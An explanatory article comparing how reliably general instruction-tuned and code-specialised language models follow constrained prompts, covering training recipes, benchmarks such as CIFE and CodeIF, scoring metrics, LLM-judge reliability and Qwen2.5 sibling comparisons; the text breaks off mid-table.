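# Whether general instruction-tuned models follow constrained prompts more reliably than code-specialised models

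## The two kinds of model and what a constrained prompt asks of them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, including prose and program code. It computes how likely each possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) is, picks one, and repeats. Developers train some of these models to handle every kind of request and others mainly to write software. Users of both kinds often attach rules to their requests, such as sorting a list without a built-in sorting function, naming variables in snake_case, or returning only valid JSON. Which kind follows such rules more reliably matters to anyone choosing a model. The two kinds share most of their training, and the differences are easier to see stage by stage.

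### How developers make each kind

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the network over a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to improve its predictions of the next token. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but it has no particular tendency to carry out requests. Given a question, it may answer or may produce five more questions, since both are plausible continuations.

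In instruction tuning, the developer trains the base model further on pairs of requests and good answers. If the pairs cover all subjects, including code, the result is an ordinary general-purpose chat model.

For a code-specialised model, the developer usually adds a step in between called continued pretraining, which trains an existing base model further on new text, mostly source code and technical writing. (Some developers pretrain on code from the start, as with StarCoder.) *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual route in detail. Alibaba started with its general Qwen2.5 models and continued pretraining them on a mixture that was about 70% code. The first pass used single files, and the second used whole repositories, with much longer inputs, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. In both passes the model was also trained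 to fill a gap in the middle of a file, which is what a code editor's autocomplete needs.

Hui and colleagues then instruction-tuned the model, as is done for any chat model, first on tens of millions of rough request-and-answer samples and then on millions of better ones. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to favour the better of two candidate answers. They ran test cases to check the code for self-contained problems and used another language model to judge the rest. The samples differed greatly from a generalist's because the team removed most of those without code, having found that too many of them hurt the model's code-generation scores.

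A newer recipe has the same order of stages. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the developers started from the general-purpose Qwen3-Next base model and continued pretraining on code and on records of software agents at work. After instruction tuning, they trained several expert copies, including ones for web development and software engineering, and then trained one final model to reproduce the experts' abilities. They released a base version and an instruction-tuned version, the second of which is the one to use for following instructions.

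A typical code-specialised model in use is also instruction-tuned, and it differs from a generalist in emphasis. The cleanest way to study the difference is to compare a generalist with a code-specialised model of the same family, generation and size, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Even these siblings differ in both later pretraining and instruction data, so a gap between them is not enough to show which of the two caused it.

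### One prompt, worked through

A constraint is an explicit requirement in a prompt that someone can check separately from whether the answer solves the task. A constrained prompt states a task and at least one constraint. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints each, opens with a good example.

The prompt is for a web service that registers new users. It names two Python libraries, FastAPI for building web services and Pydantic for checking the shape of incoming data. The rest lists requirements for validation, password storage, database access and the numeric status codes the service should return. The model's code is short and looks like what a hurried programmer might write. It defines a request with an email and a password, inserts both into a database, and returns a success message.

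| Requirement in the prompt | What the code does | Verdict by Gunnu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use FastAPI and Pydantic | Uses both | Met |
| Use parameterised SQL, which keeps user input apart from the database command | Does so | Met |
| Check that the email is well formed and the password has at least 12 characters; otherwise answer 422 (invalid input) | Accepts any two strings | Violated |
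| Store only a bcrypt hash, an irreversible scrambling of the password | Stores the password as typed | Violated |
| On success, answer 201 (created) with a status and a numeric user ID | Returns the status alone, with the default code 200 | Not on the checklist |
| Answer 409 (conflict) if the user already exists | Has no branch for this | Not on the checklist |

The code scores two of four on the published checklist and two of six on a fuller one. The fraction depends on how one divides the prompt into items, which involves judgement. Gunnu and colleagues' wording is also slightly harsh when they note that the code gives no 422 responses, because FastAPI sends one automatically when a field is missing. But a malformed address or a three-letter password still goes straight into the database.

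The code does its task, which is to register a user. It would pass a test that submits a new address with a long password and then checks the database for a new row. Such tests measure functional correctness, meaning whether code does what the task requires. They don't measure adherence, the degree to which an answer satisfies its constraints. The code breaks the bcrypt rule, for example, but nobody using the service from outside can see how it stores passwords. Hashing a password takes a line or two of Python, so lack of programming skill is unlikely to explain the omission. Partial adherence is common. Strong models in the benchmark satisfy over 90% of individual constraints but satisfy all of a task's constraints only 39 to 66% of the time.

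Task and constraint are not always this easy to separate. Gunnu and colleagues define a constraint as a requirement on how code should be written or behave, and including behaviour makes the definition broad. One of their sample constraints is to exclude any combination that contains the number 7, which many programmers would count as part of the problem. A model that is better at programming will appear to follow such constraints more reliably, even if it is no better at following rules about form.

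### Why code training might help, and why it might hurt

There is a reasonable argument that code-specialised models should follow constrained prompts more reliably than general ones. A missing bracket stops a program from running, and a misspelt variable name usually breaks it, so a model trained on a lot of code has had extensive training in getting form exactly right. Developers can also check code automatically, which makes it easy to reward exactness during training.

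Coding agents, for example, act by emitting tool calls, structured messages that the surrounding program reads and carries out, and each programming tool has its own format for them. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers filtered malformed calls out of its training data, mixed in many different formats, and penalised the tokens of invalid calls during reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). They then measured how often models produced exactly the right format for five tools. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 92.7%, against 49.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 93.7% for the generalist DeepSeek-V3.2.

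I̶t̶ would be a mistake to credit code as such with that result.

The team reports that models struggled with the variety of formats and overfitted when trained on only one, so the exactness came from dedicated training. A general model also did slightly better on the same test.

Code training could instead make a model follow constrained prompts less reliably, because source files contain few examples of a person making a request and someone else fulfilling it exactly. Further training on such files can also weaken habits the model already had. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says that instruction following "may not emerge reliably" from continued pretraining because ordinary documents dominate the data, so the team mixed in a small amount of instruction data at that stage. The filtering that Hui and colleagues describe could have a similar effect, since a model trained on few requests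 without code gets little practice at rules such as "answer in two sentences".

A model can specialise in code without losing much general knowledge. Qwen3-Coder-Next scores 87.73 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its generalist counterpart scores 87.87. The specialised model could still be worse at keeping to a word limit, which MMLU does not measure.

Microsoft promotes one of its coding models for how well it follows instructions. *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the model beat Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model from Anthropic, by 28.9 points on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, and by 14.5 points on a second test, which grades answers against written rubrics. These results are evidence against the idea that coding models are bound to be poor at following general instructions. They reveal little about the cause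 of the lead, since the two models come from different companies and differ in far more than how much code they were trained on.

Both expectations could hold, each for different constraints. Training on code might help a model follow rules about JSON and naming but not rules about tone.

### An early test

*Evaluating Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models on Code Comprehension and Generation* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this on ten open instruction-tuned models with 6 to 16 billion parameters (weights), when such models were only months old. The four tasks were spotting defects, spotting duplicated code, writing the assertion that completes a unit test, and summarising a function. The models are long obsolete, but one comparison among them is still useful.

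Alpaca-7B and CodeAlpaca-7B are both fine-tuned from LLaMA, the first on general instructions and the second on instructions about code. With no examples in the prompt, Alpaca scored higher on three of the four code tasks: duplicates (22.1 to 1.4), assertions (5.3 to 4.4) and summaries (32 to 9). It scored lower on defects (45.8 to 51.9). Yuan and colleagues concluded that models tuned on code instructions do not necessarily outperform models tuned on general ones, even on code tasks. They suggest that general instruction sets already contain some code, and that their other data helps a model understand instructions.

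Alpaca and CodeAlpaca are an imperfect comparison. Alpaca had 52,000 training samples and CodeAlpaca 20,000, so quantity may explain some of the gap. CodeAlpaca also had no continued pretraining on code, so it isn't fully code-specialised. WizardCoder-15B was built on a code model, StarCoder, and trained on code instructions. It beat every other instruction-tuned model in the study on three of the four tasks, but it was also larger than most of them.

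Yuan and colleagues also counted how often each answer had the required form, whether or not it was correct, which measures adherence almost in isolation. The defect and duplicate prompts called for YES or NO, and both Alpaca models complied at least 97% of the time. On assertions, Alpaca produced an assertion statement in 97.5% of cases and CodeAlpaca in 6.4%. But the kind of tuning did not by itself determine compliance, since WizardCoder, which was trained heavily on code, reached 95.4% and Dolly-7B, a generalist, reached only 13.6%.

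CodeAlpaca's result on duplicates is the registration example in reverse. Every answer had the right form, and the score for correctness was 1.4.

CodeGen-6B, which was pretrained on code and had no instruction tuning, has the most lopsided results. With no example in the prompt, at most 0.4% of its answers had the required form on any of the three tasks. One worked example raised that to between 77.8% and 96.6%, and raised CodeAlpaca's rate on assertions from 6.4% to 94.0%. Both models could evidently produce the form, but the written instruction alone was not enough to elicit it.

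### Which coding lines remain

OpenAI has since folded its separate line of coding models, Codex, into its general models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* names GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, as the last separate Codex model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes the next model as incorporating its predecessor's coding abilities. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026) that the new model beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all the relevant benchmarks. However, in OpenAI's own table, GPT-5.4 scored 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%. In April, OpenAI's Romain Huet confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that there was no longer a separate coding line.

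Microsoft has gone the other way, following MAI-Code-1-Flash with MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, which GitHub (2026) added to its Copilot programming assistant on 17 November. One customer quoted on Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* page trained the Flash model further on the customer's own history of fixes under MISRA, a rulebook for automotive code. The customer had collected cases where other companies' leading models produced fixes that needed human rework, and in 44% of them the retrained model's fix was ready to merge. Because the sample contains only the other models' failures, the figure does not measure which model is better overall.

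Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder-Next in 2026 as a separate coding model alongside the general Qwen3-Next. Alibaba's newer open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has no coder label, although TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) lists coding among the uses it was designed for.

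## How obedience to constraints is scored

Researchers compare the two kinds of model by checking whether an answer meets each constraint, then combining the results into one score. How they do either step can change which model scores higher.

### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, and task i has k_i constraints. Let a_ij be 1 if the answer to task i satisfies constraint j, and 0 if it doesn't. The strict satisfaction rate (CSR) is the share of tasks on which the answer satisfies every constraint:

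$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i} a_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only when every verdict is 1, so a single miss costs the whole task. The soft satisfaction rate (SSR) is the share of constraints satisfied in each task, averaged over tasks. If the answer to task i satisfies m_i of its k_i constraints, then

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{k_i}$$

Take two imaginary models and three tasks with four constraints each.

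| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | SSR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Model B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Model A has the higher SSR and model B has the higher CSR. A programmer who reads and repairs every answer might reasonably prefer A, because each of its answers needs one fix. If another program uses the output without human review, A's answers never work, while B's work two times out of three.

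Real models also swap places in this way. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third on the strict score and eleventh on the average one. Part of that fall may come from how the average is calculated. It pools every constraint from every prompt, so prompts with many constraints count for more than they do in the strict score. In Gunnu and colleagues' results, the code-specialised DeepSeek-Coder-33B beats the generalist Granite-3.1-8B on CSR and narrowly loses to it on SSR. But Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found that their models kept the same order on both kinds of score when writing prose under up to ten rules.

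Neither score takes account of whether the code works. Gunnu and colleagues therefore add a joint score, C2A, which is the share of answers that are both correct and fully adherent. With c_i equal to 1 if the code for task i is completely correct and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{C2A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\prod_{j=1}^{k_i} a_{ij}$$

C2A, which can never exceed CSR, is probably the most useful of the three metrics to someone who wants working code, but it is a poor measure of obedience because a model can raise it by programming better. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-33B scores lower than the generalist Granite-3.3-8B on CSR (0.358 to 0.393) but higher on C2A (0.172 to 0.152).

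*CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,200 tasks in four programming languages, reports CSR, SSR and two other scores. The dependency-aware score credits a constraint only if the answer also satisfies the constraints it depends on. The longest-run score divides the length of the longest unbroken run of satisfied constraints in each task's list by the length of the list, so it depends partly on the order of the list.

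### How small gaps grow

If a model satisfies each constraint independently with probability p, it satisfies all k constraints with probability p^k. With seven constraints, about the average in Gunnu and colleagues' benchmark, a model that satisfies each one 95% of the time would fully satisfy 0.95^7, or about 70%, of tasks. At 90% per constraint, it would fully satisfy about 48%. A gap of five points per constraint therefore becomes a gap of 22 points per task. With thirteen constraints, about the average in CodeIF, the figures are 51% and 25%.

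The same two models can have similar scores on one benchmark and very different scores on another, even if each model follows individual rules equally well on both. A gap in CSR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many constraints each task had.

Treating constraint failures as independent is only an approximation, because some constraints depend on the same feature of the answer and fail together. Vasileva measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraints, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the two always fail together. The mean was only 0.067, but a few pairs reached about 0.5. In one of those pairs, both constraints depended on the number of sentences, so an answer with the wrong number failed both. The same happens in code when a model leaves out a required function and so breaks every rule about that function.

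Failures also cluster in hard tasks. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations that introduce constraints at different turns, compared actual pass rates with the rates expected if constraints failed independently of each other. Actual rates were higher by 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. When failures fall on the same tasks, more of the other tasks pass.

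A third complication is that p, the success rate for a single rule, can change when other rules are added. Harada and colleagues tested the multiplication rule on Python tasks with up to six style rules. When they multiplied success rates measured with each rule alone, the prediction for six rules was off by 0.31 on average. When they used rates measured with all six rules present, the error fell to 0.01, so most of the original error came from changes in the rates, not from multiplying them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time alongside the other five.

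Multiplying per-constraint success rates is also risky when the rate is a published average. In Vasileva's results for eight constraints, models satisfied about 41% of individual constraints and all eight in 5.7% of cases, whereas raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%. The average combines strong and weak models, and easy and very hard constraints. Most of the complete successes presumably come from strong models and easy prompts.

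### Check functions and LLM judges

The verdicts come from one of two sources. The first is a check function, a short program that tests whether an answer satisfies a constraint. To check for snake_case, for instance, it can parse the code, collect the variable names and compare each one with a pattern. It always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Harada and colleagues chose most of their code rules from those that Pylint, a standard style checker for Python, can verify, such as indentation with spaces, a description in every function and a limit on line length.

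Researchers use an LLM judge to score constraints that a short program can't check, such as a requirement that a comment explain a function's purpose clearly. The judge is a language model that receives the request, the constraint and the answer, and returns yes or no.

Where both methods are possible, check functions are usually better than a model judge. Harada and colleagues scored the same prose answers both ways. With five rules per prompt, 57.4% of answers satisfied every rule according to the check functions, compared with 81.5% according to GPT-4o. With more rules, the figures fell to 21.3% and 65.7%. GPT-4o missed many violations, and its scores greatly understated the decline as rules were added.

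*OpenComputer* (2026) compares programmed checks and an LLM judge with human markers on 120 tasks that AI agents carried out on a computer. On individual items, the programmed checks agreed with the humans 97.3% of the time and the LLM judge 92.2%. On whole tasks, the programmed checks matched the human verdict in 113 cases and the judge in 95. The judge worked from screenshots, which is harder than reading code, so the size of the gap may not carry over. Judging errors would still accumulate across constraints, just as a model's own errors do. A judge that wrongly and independently fails 5% of satisfied constraints would give a perfect model a CSR of about 0.70 on seven-constraint tasks and an SSR of 0.95.

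The models used as judges have improved. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared 18 models' verdicts on single requirements with human verdicts. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on satisfied requirements and on violated ones, so that a judge cannot do well by marking every requirement as satisfied. On long records of coding agents' work, the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4, close to the 90.5 that human markers averaged against the final agreed labels. Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.6. The 18 did not include the judges used in the two code benchmarks, GPT-4-1106-Preview for CodeIF and GPT-4o-mini for Gunnu and colleagues' CIFE, which are both much older than the top-scoring models.

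### Human checks on the two code benchmarks

Yan and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate CodeIF's lists of constraints, starting from about 20 detailed examples, and then used GPT-4-1106-Preview to mark the answers. To check the marking, three experts judged a sample of 150 items by hand. Their verdicts correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4-1106-Preview's and at 0.85 with one another's.

The judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This supports the overall scores, but gives weaker support to comparisons between kinds of model. If the 150 items were spread evenly over the 35 models tested, each model would have about four, too few to show whether the judge treats code-specialised models differently. A correlation can also stay high when one marker consistently gives higher scores than another.

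CIFE relied even more on GPT-4o-mini, which picked the relevant categories for each task, extracted the constraints already present, proposed new ones and helped human annotators filter the result. The same model then judged both adherence and correctness. Two professional developers checked a sample of the adherence verdicts. Gunnu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.83 between the judge and the developers and 0.84 between the two developers.

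Those figures make it unlikely that GPT-4o-mini often misread its own constraints when marking, but they don't address which constraints it proposed. A general chat model may propose some kinds of rule more often than others, such as handling empty input gracefully, and those rules could be more familiar to other general models than to a code-specialised one.

C2A also depends on the correctness verdicts, which are a bigger worry. The human study covered the quality of the constraints and the adherence verdicts, but not correctness, and CIFE runs no unit tests. Judging code by reading it is difficult. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), GPT-4o scored 52.4% at recognising whether solutions to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, met their descriptions. A more structured prompt raised that to 85.4%. *Are LLMs Reliable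 Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that judges often reject correct code, and do so more often when prompted to explain their verdict and propose corrections. Gunnu and colleagues ask for a reason with each verdict, but not for corrections.

### What each method could do to a comparison

Some of a judge's mistakes depend on style, so they could favour either generalists or code-specialised models, whereas random mistakes would only blur the difference between them. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took correct and incorrect programs by human programmers, changed them in ways that didn't affect what they did, and asked several models, including GPT-4o, whether each program was correct.

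Moon and colleagues found that adding the comment "correct code" at the top of Python programs raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs from 84.7% to 92.2% and lowered its rejection of incorrect ones from 63.1% to 51.0%. A comment that misdescribed the task cut acceptance of correct programs to 60.5%. Longer variable names generally made judges more lenient. If general and code-specialised models differ in how much they comment or how they name variables, these biases could produce a difference in C2A. The study tested verdicts on correctness, so the effect on adherence verdicts is less certain.

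Judges can also shrink a real gap between models. Xu and colleagues had three models mark the same answers from 14 models. The choice of judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average, but the rankings barely changed. One judge, GPT-OSS 120B, marked weak models higher and strong models lower than the other two did. It also marked its own answers up by 2.8 points, but it marked up two unrelated weak models by more, so Xu and colleagues saw no clear sign of self-preference. Rankings under one judge are therefore more reliable than absolute scores, and scores from different judges should not be compared.

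Scores from check functions don't depend on a preference for certain comment styles, but these functions limit what a benchmark can test. Researchers who want exact marking will choose rules about line length, naming and layout, and leave out rules about clarity or tone. On code tasks, this may favour code-specialised models, which have been trained on large amounts of neatly formatted source code.

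Scoring can also go wrong before the check, when a program extracts the part of the reply to be marked. A chat model may add a friendly introduction or put a phrase in bold, and a crude check can count that against it. Xu and colleagues dropped one constraint on bullet points because its check failed any reply with an asterisk that wasn't a bullet marker, including those used for bold text. Vasileva's prompts told models to put their answers between markers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the markers were missing, the program checked the whole reply, including any reasoning left in it.

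It is fair to mark a model down for adding a friendly introduction if the prompt says to return only valid JSON. If the prompt asks only for a function with snake_case names, an introduction breaks no rule, and a check that fails the answer for including one measures chattiness rather than obedience.

### The same request in other words

All the scores so far average over tasks and use one wording of each, so they don't measure whether a model that obeys a request would still obey it if the user phrased it slightly differently. Suppose one model passes every wording of 80% of tasks and no wording of the rest, while another passes 80% of the wordings of every task. Both have an average adherence of 80%, but users of the second model can't rely on it for any task, because it fails some wordings of each one.

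In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (December 2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues measured how reliably language models follow instructions. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For each prompt, they had a language model write nine close variants. Three rephrased the request, three added a compatible constraint that did not count towards the score, and three changed a detail such as the word limit or the setting. An automated checker filtered out faulty variants. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

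Reliable@10 is the share of the 541 cases in which a model passes the original prompt and all nine variants. The study tested 46 models, normally taking the most likely token at each step to limit the effect of chance.

| Model | Original prompt only | All ten versions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
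| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5 had the smallest drop and Qwen3-0.6B the largest. The headline figures overstate the effect of wording alone because only a third of the variants are pure rephrasings. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, and the original and all three extra-constraint variants in 86.5%.

Some of the drop also comes from requiring all ten attempts to succeed. If each attempt independently had a 95.9% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 66% of the time. GPT-5's 78.4% is higher because its failures are concentrated in particular cases.

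Dong and colleagues also compared the effect of changing a prompt with the effect of random sampling. They ran each original prompt ten times with random sampling and counted how often a model passed all ten runs. Two models did so more often than they passed all ten different versions of a prompt. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed all ten repeated runs in 85.6% of cases, against 71.0% for the ten versions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a generalist, the figures were 53.0% and 34.8%. In a smaller trial with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail.

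Rankings also changed, with Gemma-3-27B placing 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10. Dong and colleagues compared models by size, generation, openness and use of reasoning, but not by how much code they had trained on, so their results do not show whether code-specialised models are more or less stable than generalists. If a benchmark uses only one wording per task, a lead of a few points for either kind of model could depend on that wording.

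## Comparisons within one model family

CodeIF, the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, includes a generalist and a code-specialised model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family at each of five sizes. The code-specialised model scores higher at three sizes and the generalist at two, but most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

### What a sibling pair holds constant

Models from different developers differ in so many ways that the effect of specialisation is hard to see. On CodeIF, four general models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, have strict satisfaction rates (CSR) between 0.145 and 0.171. That 0.026 range is more than twice the gap between the general and code-specialised Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. Size has a far larger effect, with CSR for the general Qwen2.5 models rising from 0.034 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.294 at 32 billion.

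Comparing a general model with a code-specialised model from the same base removes most of this variation, because the two share an architecture, a parameter count and all of the original pretraining. They still differ in continued pretraining and instruction data. The code model has also had more pretraining in total, so part of any lead it has could come from the extra training, whether or not that training was on code.

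Separating the two main differences would take four models. One developer would have to take a general base model and a code-pretrained one, and tune a copy of each on general instructions and another copy on code instructions. Comparing two models with the same base would then isolate the instruction data, and comparing two with the same instruction data would isolate the continued pretraining. Alibaba's released pairs supply only two of the four, the all-general one and the all-code one. The gap between them is the net result of both changes, which can cancel out. If code pretraining raised adherence by five points and narrower instruction data lowered it by five, the siblings would score the same. (Alpaca and CodeAlpaca, the 2023 pair, come closer to isolating the instruction data, since both start from LLaMA.)

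### What CodeIF asks for

CodeIF's 1,200 tasks come from two older programming benchmarks, McEval and FullStackBench, with 353 in Java, 348 in Python, 269 in C++ and 230 in Go. Each task has 12.9 constraints on average, built from 50 templates with blanks for details such as a name or a number. Half the tasks form an easy set, averaging 12.0 constraints, and the other half form a hard set, averaging 13.8.

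Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4 each task with a randomly generated list of templates. They instructed it to fill in the blanks, adapt the rules to the task, change contradictory rules where possible, and delete as few as it could. The resulting lists are a little artificial. Few programmers would ask for a function with no if statements, for instance, though a model that follows instructions should still be able to write one. Yan and colleagues report that models often ignored such prohibitions and got naming conventions wrong.

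The tested model receives the task and the list of constraints, with an instruction to follow them exactly, and writes one answer at temperature 0, which minimises randomness. A judge model then marks each constraint as met or not met. Nobody runs the code, so a program that crashes can still get full marks.

### The five Qwen2.5 pairs

The table gives each pair's CSR and its soft satisfaction rate (SSR) over all 1,200 tasks.

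| Size | Generalist CSR | Coder CSR | Generalist SSR | Coder SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.034 | **0.058** | 0.265 | **0.358** |
| 3B | 0.078 | **0.097** | 0.415 | **0.445** |
| 7B | **0.153** | 0.142 | **0.535** | 0.514 |
| 14B | **0.238** | 0.218 | **0.610** | 0.596 |
| 32B | 0.294 | **0.365** | 0.680 | **0.736** |

The code-specialised model scores higher at the two smallest sizes and the largest, and the general model scores higher at the two middle sizes. This holds for CSR, SSR, and CodeIF's dependency-aware and longest-run scores. Because all four are computed from the same yes-or-no verdicts, their agreement is not independent evidence.

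The results up to 14B, but not at 32B, fit a simple explanation in which extra code training helps very small models satisfy rules about code because they are poor programmers, and the benefit fades as general ability grows. Between 14B and 32B, the generalist's CSR rises by 0.056 and the coder's by 0.147, the largest step in either series. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B even beats the 72B generalist, which scores 0.281. CodeIF's results don't indicate why the 32B coder is unusually good.

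Difficulty has a more consistent effect. At every size, the coder does better relative to its sibling on the easy set than on the hard one. At 14B, for example, the two score almost the same on easy tasks (0.279 for the generalist, 0.276 for the coder), and nearly all of the generalist's lead comes from hard ones (0.198 to 0.160). The 32B coder leads by 0.085 on easy tasks and 0.056 on hard ones. But its lead in SSR is larger on the hard set, so the pattern holds only for complete success.

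### How much could be chance

A CSR measured on 1,200 tasks would come out slightly differently on another 1,200 of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If the generalist's score is p_g and the coder's is p_c, and the two are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_g(1-p_g) + p_c(1-p_c)}{N}}$$

For the 7B pair this gives

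$$\sqrt{\frac{0.153 \times 0.847 + 0.142 \times 0.858}{1200}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2514}{1200}} \approx 0.0145$$

The gap of 0.011 is about three quarters of one standard error, which is well within what chance produces. For the 32B pair,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.294 \times 0.706 + 0.365 \times 0.635}{1200}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4393}{1200}} \approx 0.0191$$

and the gap of 0.071 is 3.7 standard errors. The same calculation for all five pairs gives:

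| Size | Coder's CSR minus generalist's | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +0.024 | 0.0085 | 2.8 |
| 3B | +0.019 | 0.0115 | 1.6 |
| 7B | −0.011 | 0.0145 | 0.8 |
| 14B | −0.020 | 0.0171 | 1.2 |
| 32B | +0.071 | 0.0191 | 3.7 |

By the usual threshold of about two standard errors, the coder's leads at 1.5B and 32B are real differences on tasks like these, but the generalist's leads at 7B and 14B may be due to chance. The 1.5B result matters little in practice because both models fail more than nine tasks in ten. From 14B to 32B, the gap shifts towards the coder by 0.091, or about 3.5 standard errors, which is too much to attribute to the choice of tasks. The coder leads by an average of 0.017 across the five sizes, but by only 0.003 without the 32B pair.

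The standard errors in the table are probably too large, because they were calculated as if the two siblings' scores were independent. Both siblings answered the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the difference between their scores varies less than the formula implies.

Task-by-task results would show how much smaller the standard error is. Only tasks that exactly one of the two models gets fully right contribute to the gap. Let b be the number that only the code-specialised model gets fully right, c the number that only the general model does, and N the total number of tasks. The gap is (b − c)/N, and if the two models were really equal, its standard error would be about √(b + c)/N.

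At 7B the generalist succeeds on about 13 more tasks than the coder. That gap would reach two standard errors only if the two models had different outcomes on no more than about 44 of the 1,200 tasks. Since they succeed on roughly 184 and 170 tasks, they would need about 155 successes in common. That much overlap seems unlikely for two models that fail most of the benchmark, so even with paired data the gap would probably fall short of two standard errors. Paired data would still show whether the models fail on the same tasks or succeed on different ones, which matters to anyone who could send each request to the more suitable model.

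The calculation doesn't account for other sources of error. CodeIF has one wording per task and relies on one judge. Each size also has only one coder and one generalist, and a second training run with the same recipe might produce a somewhat better or worse model. The calculation therefore supports the claim that this 32B coder beats this 32B generalist on CodeIF, but not a broader claim about code specialisation at 32B.

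### Differences by language and type of rule

The generalists' leads at 7B and 14B don't extend to Python. At 14B, the generalist has the higher CSR in Java (0.265 to 0.206), Go (0.281 to 0.235) and, barely, C++, but the coder is ahead in Python (0.216 to 0.188). The coder's SSR in Python is higher at all five sizes, although by less than 0.01 at 7B. At 32B, the coder leads in every language on both scores, with its largest CSR lead in Python (0.342 to 0.231) and its smallest in Go (0.322 to 0.311). Each comparison uses only 230 to 353 tasks, so most of the differences are within two standard errors. The 32B gap in Python is an exception, at 3.3 standard errors.

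Yan and colleagues also break the results down by eight constraint categories. The next table shows the code-specialised model's satisfaction rate minus the general model's at the three larger sizes.

| Category | Example of a rule | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | No line longer than a set number of characters | −0.005 | −0.028 | +0.046 |
| Structural control | Use no for-loops | −0.006 | −0.059 | +0.073 |
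| Variable | Give a named variable a set starting value | −0.035 | −0.029 | +0.063 |
| Interface | Define an interface with a given name | −0.046 | +0.077 | +0.051 |
| Function | Call no function on a list of banned ones | −0.040 | −0.004 | +0.040 |
| Class | Define a class with a given name | −0.020 | +0.008 | +0.016 |
| File | Import certain libraries | −0.028 | +0.014 | +0.094 |
| Combination | Give a named class certain methods | −0.033 | +0.035 | +0.083 |

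No type of rule consistently favours one kind of model across sizes. At 14B, the generalist is better at restrictions on how the code may be written, including loops and line lengths, and the coder is better at building the interfaces and classes that a rule describes. But at 7B the generalist's biggest lead is on interfaces, and at 32B the coder leads by more on loops and other control structures than on interfaces. The two smallest coders lead in all eight categories.

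### A second benchmark reverses one result

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, tested two of the same Qwen2.5 models with very different rules. They added five rules to each of 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, an existing benchmark with unit tests. They drew these from a set of 30 rules based on professional style guides. Examples include a maximum number of branches per function and a standard documentation format. Check functions test whether the code complies, and 27 of the 30 use Ruff, a widely used Python style checker.

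Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct are from the same generation but differ in size, so they are not a matched pair. Comparing them is still informative because both benchmarks include them.

| Measure | Generalist, 72B | Coder, 32B |
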